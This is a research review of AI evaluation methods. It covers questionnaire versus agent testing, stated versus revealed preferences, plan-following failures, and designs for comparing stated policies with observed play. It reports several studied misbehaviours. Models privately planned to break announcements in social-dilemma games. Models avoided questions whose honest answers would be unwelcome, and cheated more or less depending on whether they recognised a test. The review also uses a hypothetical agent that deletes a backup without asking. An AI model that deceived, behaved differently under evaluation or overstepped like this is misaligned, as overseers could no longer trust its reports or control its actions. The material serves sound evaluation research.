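Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that asking a model what it would do in a described situation reveals little about agents built on that model. To draw conclusions about agents from the answers, researchers have to assume that the answers carry over from the bare model to the model inside a *scaffold*, the software that makes it an agent. They also have to assume that behaviour in the tested situations carries over to the many situations an agent will meet.

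They give four reasons to doubt the first assumption. First, the inputs differ. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself, while an agent would have to learn about the replacement from an email, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. Second, an agent can combine many small actions instead of choosing from a short list. Third, its actions have consequences that it then responds to, perhaps over hundreds of steps. Fourth, the scaffold changes how the model processes information by giving it a memory and prompting it to plan.

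In some experiments, models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These findings make it risky to infer an agent's safety from its chat answers, although they don't show how often chat answers and agent behavior differ in ordinary use.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish two ways a model's answer could still be informative. The model might process the description much as it would the real situation, so that its answer is a sample of its behaviour. Or it might be predicting what it would do, which works only if it knows how it would act and reports this truthfully.

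Blandfort and Pawar's results mainly concern prediction, and they suggest that models can be poor at forecasting their own behaviour even in a chat without a scaffold. Given only a description, models predicted their own behaviour no better on the five evaluations with short exchanges (correlations from −0.11 to 0.08) than on the four agentic ones (0.00 to 0.19).

With the exact test material, the correlations did differ, ranging from 0.20 to 0.43 for the short exchanges and from 0.06 to 0.22 for the agentic tasks. That fits the argument about scaffolds, but in the agentic tasks the model saw only the opening situation, so it also had much more to guess.

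It is harder to tell whether models don't know what they would do or know but don't say. To make it easier for a model to admit to a behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. The answers still didn't correlate with the model's behaviour. This makes it more plausible that models don't know what they would do, but it doesn't rule out deliberate misstatement.

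Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also argue that answers which change with small changes in wording can't be reliable predictions. Models' forecasts were quite stable when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the same question, so random variation doesn't explain why the forecasts failed. Wording did matter in at least one case. Llama 4 Maverick denied that it would ever use a forbidden tool until the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time. Its answers then correlated with its behaviour at 0.47, but the same prompt didn't work on the other models.

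Some questionnaires may be useful for narrower purposes. Asking which of two situations was more likely to lead a model to misbehave gave an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for asking about each one separately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would accept a questionnaire for agents if its developers showed that it measured what they claimed. The developers could start by training models to misbehave in known ways and checking that the questionnaire identifies them. For now, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend testing agents in realistic scenarios, but the failed copies of the lethal scenario show that a realistic format isn't enough.

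### Stated values and hypothetical choices

Evaluators also ask models about their general values and compare the answers with the models' choices in specific cases. Economists call the answers *stated preferences* and the choices *revealed preferences*. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models to endorse or reject a principle and then gave them specific cases. The probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

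Some of these differences aren't inconsistencies. One general question asks whether people prioritise looks over financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching case, the model plays Peter and chooses which of two women he likes. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still make Peter an exception. Another question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational roles, and in the matching case the model chooses "she" or "he" for a nurse. A mismatch here does count against the model, but its first answer was about what models should do, not a prediction of what it would do.

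The size of the gap also depends on which answers the evaluator allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. They derived one ranking from direct questions about which of two values mattered more, and the other from the model's choices in 3,000 described dilemmas. In some versions, models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

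| Direct questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

Llama's choices in the dilemmas were the same in the first two rows, so the gap narrowed only because the direct questions no longer forced it to rank values it had no clear preference between. In the last row, many models stayed neutral so often that they left few choices for building a ranking. A low figure there is therefore poor evidence that they contradict themselves.

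The format also affected whether more capable models looked more consistent. Across 16 models, the correlation between general capability and agreement between rankings was 0.58 in the second version and −0.2 in the first.

"Depends" may well be the most informative answer, because a ranking of values cannot express a conditional policy. A model might put privacy first unless someone's life is in danger. Forcing it to rank privacy against protecting people would create an inconsistency that asking "depends on what?" could resolve.

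Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the model's choices match the ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. Sixteen ranked values may be too many to apply, since an earlier study they cite had more success with three.

### When models have to do what they choose

In both of these studies, the "revealed" choices were still answers about imaginary cases. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the models in Gu and colleagues' study faced no consequences. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they picked. The tasks included answering real Quora questions and doing professional work from GDPval, a benchmark drawn from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the professional work after about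 300 tokens (pieces of words) to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. For output of the same length, they generally picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. An evaluator would not find this preference by asking a model to rank privacy against truthfulness.

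Nearly all the models preferred "leisure" questions to every kind of question from real people. Wang and colleagues created the leisure questions by letting models write about whatever they liked and then working out questions that would produce similar texts. Subject matter may not fully explain the preference, because an AI system wrote the leisure questions and the models also preferred well-written questions.

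Models also strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect implies that if two questions differed only in this respect, a model would choose the more comfortable one about 86% of the time. A model could sincerely say that it would always tell users the truth, and do so in every answer, while avoiding the questions that test it. An evaluator who assigns the questions would never see this avoidance.

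Requiring a model to do the task it chooses makes the choice more like observed play, but it isn't clear that the work matters to a model the way losing money matters to a person. An evaluator could test whether the requirement changes what models choose by offering the same pairs of tasks in two sets of fresh conversations and requiring the model to do the chosen task in only one set.

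## Why a model's actions depart from its stated plan

Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers says it will ask before deleting anything important. Forty commands later, it deletes the only backup without asking. It may not have noticed that the folder held a backup. It may have noticed but failed to connect this with its rule. Or it may have concluded that it should ask and then issued the delete command anyway. Each explanation places the failure at a different step in the process from observation to belief, reasoning, conclusion and action. It's also possible that no step failed, because the agent changed its mind or never meant to ask.

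Most research on why a model's actions depart from its stated plan uses games, where researchers can calculate what a player should believe and do. Researchers disagree about which step, from forming beliefs to acting, is least reliable, partly because they study different models and partly because each study measures only some of the steps.

### What the model believes

As a model processes its context, it computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple formulas called *linear probes* to read facts about a game from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest of their three games, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to work out from past rounds. The other two games are a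 poker game with hidden cards and The Chameleon, in which one player has to bluff about knowing a secret word.

The researchers also asked each model directly, and in four of five comparisons the probes were more accurate than the models' answers. The exception was the secret word, which required a cruder kind of probe. So a model that gives a poor answer about what the other player is likely to do may still contain better information than its answer reflects.

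A probe is trained on the right answers, so it might learn to solve the problem itself instead of reading the model's solution. To check, Sobotka and his co-authors trained the same kind of formula on the record of the game alone. It was nearly as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose A, which takes little more than counting. But it did hardly better than chance at working out the game's equilibrium or which of two types of opponent the model faced. For those questions, the model must have computed much of the answer.

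The models' information was less reliable when they had to combine several steps. When the two types of opponent differed only in how often they chose A, the larger models' hidden states revealed the right type more than 75% of the time. When the model had to keep separate counts for two kinds of round, the figure fell below 65%. The models also got worse at learning from new moves as a match went on. By the tenth round, the correlation between the changes in a model's beliefs and the ideal changes was less than half its initial value. This matters for any conditional policy because a player can't follow "defect if the other player usually defects" without tracking how often the other player defects.

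Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, used only stated beliefs but collected them at every decision. Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B played five small card, dice and board games against four kinds of opponent. After each move, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden cards or positions was. They compared its answers with the correct probabilities for an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy.

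On average, a model would have had to move 25 to 29% of its probability to match the correct answer. A player who never updated the probabilities from the start of the hand would have been closer, at 17 to 23%. The comparison is a little unfair because some opponents didn't play an equilibrium strategy. For instance, one always bet, so its bets revealed nothing about its cards.

### From belief to action

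A model with accurate beliefs can still act badly on them. In an example from Sobotka and colleagues, choosing B earns a player 9.6 points and choosing A earns 4.2 if the opponent picks A. If the opponent picks B, the player earns 7.9 for B and 4.4 for A. B is always better, so the player doesn't need any belief about the opponent to choose it, yet the player chose A in two of the three rounds shown.

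In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its own decoded beliefs than it did with its actual play. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play, while acting on its decoded beliefs would have covered about 97%. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated. A preference for one letter over the other explains part of the shortfall.

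A model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can find in its hidden states. To test this, the researchers altered the hidden states to suggest a different opponent. In the simplest game, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker it had almost no effect on gpt-oss. Putting the decoded beliefs into the prompt as text changed the models' choices much more, but the new choices didn't reliably earn more.

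Kingston and colleagues found a similar gap between actions and stated beliefs. The models chose a best reply to their own stated belief 39 to 53% of the time, compared with 36 to 38% for random choices. Excluding games in which a model mostly repeated one action regardless of the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo was 4 points below it. A figure such as 50% can't be interpreted without the chance level, because random choices agree with the stated belief half the time in the simplest poker game but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice.

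The wording of the prompts may explain some of this mismatch. The prompt about beliefs specified an opponent who couldn't be exploited, while the prompt for a move didn't specify any kind of opponent. If the model assumed a different opponent in each case, both answers could have been sensible. These were also small models with no separate reasoning stage, so larger ones may do better.

### Correct inputs, wrong conclusion

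Many models now reason in writing before they act, which lets researchers examine two more links. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examines them in Texas Hold'em poker. A player who must pay 25 chips to compete for a pot that will then hold 100 needs to win at least 25% of the time to break even. Under Wang's rule, a player folds if her chance of winning is below this break-even rate, raises if it is more than five percentage points above it, and otherwise calls (pays to stay in).

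Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the price, the rule and its decision. In one hand, it gave a 42% chance of winning and a price of 25%, and correctly worked out that it should raise if its chance of winning was above 30%. It then judged that 42% was "not significantly above" 30%, and called.

Over 791 decisions, Claude did what the rule required 61% of the time. Of the errors that Wang could interpret, 65% came from misapplying a correctly stated rule to reasonable numbers, and only 19% from a badly wrong estimate of the chance of winning. In 97% of the misapplications, the rule required a raise and Claude did something more cautious. Putting the rule in the prompt didn't help any of the three models that Wang tested.

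Wang's rule ignores how opponents will respond to a raise, so a model that knows something about poker could reasonably hesitate to follow it. Even if that explains Claude's caution, the stated rule is no better a guide to Claude's play. The agent with the backup could go wrong in the same way, by restating its rule correctly and then deciding that a particular folder wasn't important enough to ask about.

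In the next step, the model usually acted on its conclusion. Wang measured this in two ways. The first used software to search the model's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and compare them with its move. The second required the model to state its decision on a separate line.

| Model | Mismatch when software searched the reasoning | Mismatch when the model stated its decision on a separate line |
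|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the software that searched the model's reasoning for its planned action. A sentence such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the software often picked the wrong one. An evaluator who infers a model's plan from its free-form reasoning could make the same mistake.

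However, the explicit test was easy to pass because the model stated its decision and made its move in the same reply. The bidders in *Engineering Simplicity*, who stated a plan for a single bid and then placed it, were similarly reliable. Neither result shows whether models still follow a plan they stated many steps earlier.

### Plans that fade

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much a plan still affects a model's computation after the model has started work. In a text-based simulation, Llama 3.1 70B did household tasks such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. Early in each of 80 tasks, the researchers asked it to list the steps it would take. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the request and the plan deleted, and compared the model's hidden states just before each action between the two versions.

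After the model had taken one step, having the plan in its context made much less difference to its hidden states. On a scale where 0 means that the hidden states with and without the plan point in the same direction, the difference was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

This doesn't show that the model had forgotten its plan. The replay included the thoughts the model wrote before each action, which could repeat parts of the plan, so the version without the plan could recover some of it after one step. With Qwen3 32B, which reasons at length before acting, the difference grew over time instead of shrinking. The two versions also differed in length.

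In a separate test, Mehta and Datta limited how much of the conversation the model could see. Llama completed 57% of tasks with the full history and 22% with only its instructions and the last four messages. Letting it keep the plan as well didn't help (21%), since a plan is of little use to an agent that no longer knows which steps it has taken.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models followed the plans they had written for household tasks, web tasks and software repairs. The plan stayed in the context, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had completed all the checkable steps in order. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12% for Gemma 4 on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek V4 on one set of web tasks.

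On another set of web tasks, DeepSeek followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. This gap could arise even if the plan's influence on the agent never weakened. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step as planned would follow 51% of three-step plans in full, but only 11% of ten-step plans. A strict test also counts sensible changes as failures, such as skipping a planned search after finding the object in the first place the agent looked.

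When software enforced the type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. The most successful type on the household tasks involved trying several plans and keeping the best result, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

Reminding an agent of its plan is one way to distinguish lapses from decisions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of coding agents under eight conditions. The standard instructions contained a plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Other conditions changed this plan, repeated it or left it out. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and led to more successful repairs. A reminder adds no new information, so the departures it prevents would probably have been lapses.

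Other departures in the same study look more like habit or judgment. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug and seemed to adapt its approach to the problem's difficulty. Adding sensible extra steps to the plan could make results worse, particularly when those steps didn't fit the way a model usually worked. An agent that has learned its own routine in training may return to it even when the plan is different.

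### Plans that call for chance

A single action can't show that a model has departed from a plan to cooperate 70% of the time. An evaluator has to run the same situation many times and check whether the model cooperates in about 70% of the runs, and models consistently fail this test.

An early demonstration used matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player should choose heads half the time. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found that Mistral v0.3 could state this solution but chose heads in 78% of 1,000 trials. When the prompt told it to play the equilibrium strategy, it chose heads 82% of the time. When it was asked to make its choice in code, it wrote a program that tossed a fair coin.

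Silva then changed one of the prizes so that the model should have chosen heads only one time in five. The model wrote the same code for a fair coin toss. Running the code would have made up for the model's inability to randomise, but the plan was now wrong.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with 45% probability, and it did so in 2 of 100 attempts. They also gave five models a genetics problem in which the best policy was to choose gene A 40% of the time. All five worked this out, and then almost always chose gene B. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every test that required independent samples.

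*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested how accurately GPT-4o describes distributions and samples from them. When the model described a distribution in a single reply, its average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it made one random choice per reply, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52 with every prompt tested.

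Much of the problem seems to come from training models to follow instructions. In the OLMo 2 family, the error rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its last stage. Such training tends to concentrate a model's probability on one answer, so random sampling rarely produces any other. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that evens out the probabilities, isn't enough. For some tasks, Jang and her co-authors calculate that GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70–30 split, but the maximum is 2.

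Foster, whose models nearly always picked the likelier of two letters, also tested whether models randomise when a game calls for it. In his version of matching pennies, one player gets an extra-large prize for matching on a particular action. That player should still choose the action only half the time, because the opponent would avoid it if it were chosen more often. When the prize was largest, all six models chose it in at least 95% of their replies, and 96% of the people in an earlier experiment also chose it.

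Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

Gemma's argument is partly right. If the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, both actions earn the same on average, so neither is a mistake in a single game. But if the model makes the same choice in every conversation, an opponent who has played other copies of it can predict that choice.

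Access to a random-number tool helped only the models that used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the tool in nearly every decision, and its play came close to equilibrium. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced but in only 7% when one prize was larger. When a model doesn't use a working tool, its failure to randomise looks more like a choice than an inability.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that powerful models can turn a random number in the prompt into a choice with the right probabilities. An evaluator can therefore also supply the randomness, or have software run the policy as code. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to sample from the distributions they state.

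### Departures planned in advance

In the cases so far, the model had no obvious reason to misstate its plan. *When Agents Lie* studies games in which it might have one. Groups of five models played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model privately planned its action and what it would announce, then made a public announcement, and then took its final action.

One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. An expensive meal costs $6 more than a cheap one and is worth $5 more to the person who eats it. Because the bill is split, ordering the expensive meal raises a diner's own share by only $1.20. Each diner therefore does better by ordering it, but if all five do so, each ends up with a net benefit of $2 instead of $3.

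GPT-5.2 broke its announcement in 97% of cases in this game and Llama 4 Maverick in 98%. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, for over 90% of them, the model had already written in its private plan that it would announce one thing and do another.

These announcements were false when the models made them, but the planning prompt may have suggested that what they said could differ from what they planned to do. It instructed them to maximise their outcome and had separate questions about each. The final prompt showed each model its private plan again, which probably made its actions match that plan more closely.

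The two models also broke their announcements in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive meal every round. Llama announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so its groups earned almost the full $3 each. It's hard to see what Llama gained from this, but simply counting broken announcements would make both models look equally deceptive.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who works least. But it broke 62% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice.

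GPT-5.2 also broke its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, but only 4.5% of these departures were in its private plan. The paper calls the rest impulsive, but they could also come from a conditional policy, such as "volunteer unless someone else announces that they will". The planning prompt included a question about how the model would react to the announcements, but the classification used only the intended action stated in the plan.

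A falling rate of broken announcements can be misleading too, because models can become honest by changing what they announce rather than what they do. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. They kept ordering the expensive meal throughout, but by the fourth round they were announcing it truthfully.

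### Do models notice when they break a promise?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on one-round versions of the same six games. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3 30B had the lowest rate (29%) and Gemini 3 Flash the highest (68%).

The researchers wrote these promises into the prompts rather than having the models make them. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. This let them test every possible combination of promises, but it also means the experiment doesn't compare a model's own statement with its action.

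In many of the combinations, keeping the promise was pointless. In the minimum-effort game, each player earns $3 for every unit of the group's lowest effort and pays $2 for every unit of their own. Suppose a model has promised 5 units and another player has announced 0. If that player follows through, keeping the promise costs the model $10 and helps nobody.

Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The overall figure of 56.6% therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the experiment included, and isn't an estimate of how often models break promises in ordinary use. The prompts also told the models to maximise their payout and didn't ask them to keep their word.

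To find out whether the models noticed they were breaking their promises, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. The lowest score went to reasoning that never mentioned the announcement, and the highest to reasoning that discussed it strategically, for example by noting that others might also break their word. For most models, most broken promises scored low. How often a model broke promises was only weakly related to how openly it acknowledged doing so.

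The researchers conclude that most models were maximising their payoff without reflecting on the promise. That is plausible, but the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", and a short explanation can leave out something the model considered. The scores show that the models seldom mentioned the promise, but they are weaker evidence that the models didn't consider it.

### Telling the causes apart

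Suppose an evaluator has only the server agent's statement that it would ask and a log showing that it deleted the backup. The mismatch has three broad explanations. In a *failure of execution*, the agent still had the plan but didn't carry it out. In a *changed mind*, the agent adopted a different plan after making the statement. In a *false statement*, the statement never described what the agent was going to do, either because the agent lied or because it didn't know.

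The evaluator can rerun the agent from any point in the log, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the result we would expect under each explanation.

| Change to the rerun | Failure of execution | Changed mind | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the plan just before the action | Fewer departures | Little change | Little change |
| Ask for the plan again just before the action, in a copy of the conversation | The original plan | A new plan that matches the action | The original plan if the agent is lying or still mistaken |
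| Replace what the agent learned after its statement with irrelevant text of the same length | Departures continue | Departures mostly stop | Departures continue |
| Ask for the original plan in private | The original plan | The original plan | A different plan if the agent lied, the same one if it was mistaken |

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. A reminder might make a dishonest agent suspect that someone is checking, and it might persuade an agent that had changed its mind to return to its plan. An agent that lies in public may also lie in a plan it has been told is private. The replacement text has to be as long as the original because a shorter conversation could also prevent memory lapses.

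A failure of execution is especially hard to tell from an honest but mistaken forecast, because in both cases the agent sincerely repeats a plan that it doesn't follow. A useful test is to help the agent with the step suspected of failing. If an agent that says it will cooperate 70% of the time does so once it has a random-number tool, it had a real plan but lacked the means to carry it out. If the server agent still deletes backups when its rule is in view and each backup is clearly labelled, its statement probably never described its behavior accurately.

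An agent that appears to have changed its mind may still be following its original policy. For example, an agent that said it would ask before deleting a backup might delete it without asking after learning that the disk is about to fail and a newer copy exists elsewhere. If the agent would have described this exception when asked about that situation in advance, its policy never changed, and the evaluator's original question was too broad.

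## Designing an evaluation that uses both methods

An evaluator can ask the server agent in one question what it would do with a company's only backup, even if the situation arises once in 10,000 tasks. But the answer doesn't show how the agent would handle a half-finished migration that nobody thought to mention. Watching the agent work can reveal how it handles situations the evaluator didn't foresee, but will usually miss rare ones. The table compares the two methods on six things an evaluator might want to find.

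| What the evaluator wants to find | Asking for a policy | Observing play |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions between answers | Visible side by side, unless the format rules them out | Mostly hidden, because each run follows one branch |
| Rare situations | One question reaches each of them | Hidden, unless the evaluator stages them or runs very many tasks |
| Situations the questioner didn't think of | Hidden | Some turn up on their own |
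| Failures of execution | Hidden | Visible, but the evaluator needs the stated policy to identify them |
| Answers given to please | Hidden, because a flattering answer looks like a sincere one | Visible as a mismatch, unless the agent also acts to please |
| Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test | Hidden, because the question is plainly a test | Hidden if the agent recognises the staging; visible in a comparison with ordinary use |

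In the first five rows, one method can usually make up for what the other misses, but in the last row both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent says it would leave the backup alone, then does so in a staged task because it has noticed the staging. The two results agree, but both may be wrong about what the agent would do in ordinary use.

### When the model recognises a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. Each model read records of conversations and coding sessions and answered questions about where they came from. Given one record from a test and one from ordinary use, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For each of three companies, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones. The paper did not examine whether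 models use this ability when nobody asks them to.

Counting how often models mention a test can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

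Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. During each long task, the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed its success rate, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

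A small experiment by a pseudonymous researcher seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Starting the prompt with a line that called the environment "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Because the line includes what the benchmark measures, it is closer to Hsu and Arnesen's statement of purpose than to their bare announcement of a test. The two studies also used different models, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

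*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also suggests that a request's apparent purpose affects compliance. Qwen3 32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning treated the request as a user's attempt to test its boundaries.

An evaluator should run the same task with more than one apparent purpose. If the server agent asks before deleting files when the task looks like a safety check, but not when it looks like a speed trial, neither result reliably predicts its behavior in ordinary use.

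It also helps to check how easily the model can tell staged tasks from real ones. Using Li and colleagues' method, the evaluator can mix records of both and ask a fresh copy of the model to sort them. The questions need tuning for each model, because a set chosen for one can understate another's ability to tell the records apart. The real records should come from the same family of models as the model being tested, because Li and colleagues found that models rated Claude's conversations as less test-like than those of other models, even after another model rewrote the last nine messages.

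### Collecting the policy and the play

The evaluator first lists the situations, the possible actions, and which wordings count as describing the same situation. The agent then states its policy in conversations that it will not have in context during play. The evaluator should save the answers before play begins, so that nobody can reinterpret them to fit what the agent does.

The question and the task should describe the partner, the payoffs and the goal in the same words. Otherwise the wording alone could cause a mismatch, a possibility that Kingston and colleagues couldn't rule out.

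In the main arm, the agent does the tasks without seeing its policy. In a second arm, it does the same tasks with the policy in its instructions. If the agent departs from its policy in 30% of runs when the policy is hidden and in 5% when it is visible, most of the departures were probably lapses. If the rate is 30% in both arms, they probably had another cause.

The second arm helps explain why an agent departs from its stated policy, but it is a poor estimate of the agent's normal behaviour unless the deployed agent will also have the policy in its instructions. Showing a model its own words can also push its behaviour further from them, as happened with the Claude models that Mahajan and colleagues tested.

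A third arm, with irrelevant text of the same length as the policy, would show whether any longer prompt has the same effect. Kingston and colleagues found that their models sometimes played the same action whatever the situation, and that adding a memory of earlier hands made this less common in 9 of the 13 cases they could test. But they did not run a version with irrelevant text, so they couldn't rule out that the extra length alone caused the change.

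### Replaying from a saved point

A single run follows one branch of the game, but the evaluator can reach others by replaying from a saved point. Suppose the agent and a scripted partner have cooperated for three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The evaluator saves the agent's state and starts three sets of continuations. In the first, the partner keeps cooperating; in the second, it defects in round 4 and then cooperates again; in the third, it defects in rounds 4 and 5. With 40 continuations in each set, the evaluator can see from 120 short runs how the agent responds to a single defection and to a repeated one, even if real partners almost never defect.

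The agent chose all of its earlier moves itself, so this avoids the problems of invented histories. It still can't reach situations that the agent's choices rule out. Kingston and colleagues reached some of these by opening each hand with scripted moves and letting the model play on from there.

In a game, the saved state is little more than the list of moves. For an agent that uses a computer, it also has to include files, databases and tools. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, saves the state of the environment, everything the agent has seen and its tool settings. It also saves the evaluator's notes but normally keeps them out of the agent's context. The agent's stated policy needs to be saved and kept out of its context in the same way. Before each continuation, software checks that the restored files and database values match the originals. A simulated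 user then responds to the agent's new actions, because the user's old replies would make no sense after a different action.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses similar replays to find the step where a run went wrong. It discards any run it can't restore exactly. It adds nothing to the agent's messages, so the agent has no new sign that an experiment has begun.

Even a careful copy can leave something out. *RippleCP* (2026) runs two matched branches from one saved point, but its saved points don't include running processes or open tool sessions. For the server agent, the missing process might be one that was writing a second backup when the evaluator saved the state. The agent could delete the old backup in the original run and keep it in the replay, where no second backup is being written, while following the same policy both times.

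### Matching each action to its entry

The evaluator next compares each action with the part of the stated policy that covers it. In a game with a memory-1 table, software can do this by looking up the previous round. In open-ended work, somebody has to judge, for example, whether a folder of old invoices counts as "anything important". Ideally, this person doesn't see what the agent did, because knowing that it deleted the folder could influence the judgment.

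Some observed actions will have no matching entry in the agent's stated policy. The evaluator should record these separately from departures, because the agent never said what it would do in those situations. Adding the situations to the next round of questions fills gaps in the questionnaire.

A report of agreement between an agent's stated policy and its choices should include how many of the policy's entries came up in play. In Pal and colleagues' open-ended games, only two of the five did.

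When a policy involves chance, the evaluator should compare rates rather than pair each answer with one move. Suppose a model cooperates with probability 0.42 both when asked and when playing. A randomly chosen answer and a randomly chosen move will match with probability 0.42² + 0.58² ≈ 0.51, so pairing them would make a consistent model appear to contradict itself about half the time.

### Is the gap larger than the noise?

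Pal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 times what it would do after both players had defected, and it chose to cooperate in 21 answers. If the same model reached this situation 40 times in play and cooperated in 12 of them, its cooperation rate would be 0.42 when asked and 0.30 in play, a gap of 0.12.

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the whole experiment:

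√(0.42 × 0.58 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.10

The gap is about 1.2 standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in four even if the model behaved the same way in both settings, so these figures are not evidence of inconsistency.

They don't show consistency either, because the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −0.08 to 0.32, and a gap of 0.32 would be a serious mismatch. The evaluator would need about 250 answers and 250 moves to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.12 between these rates.

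This calculation assumes that the 40 moves are independent. If they came from eight matches of five moves each, and the model tended to repeat itself within a match, they might provide little more information than eight independent moves. The standard error could then be as high as 0.18. It is safer to take one move from each match, or to treat each match as a single observation.

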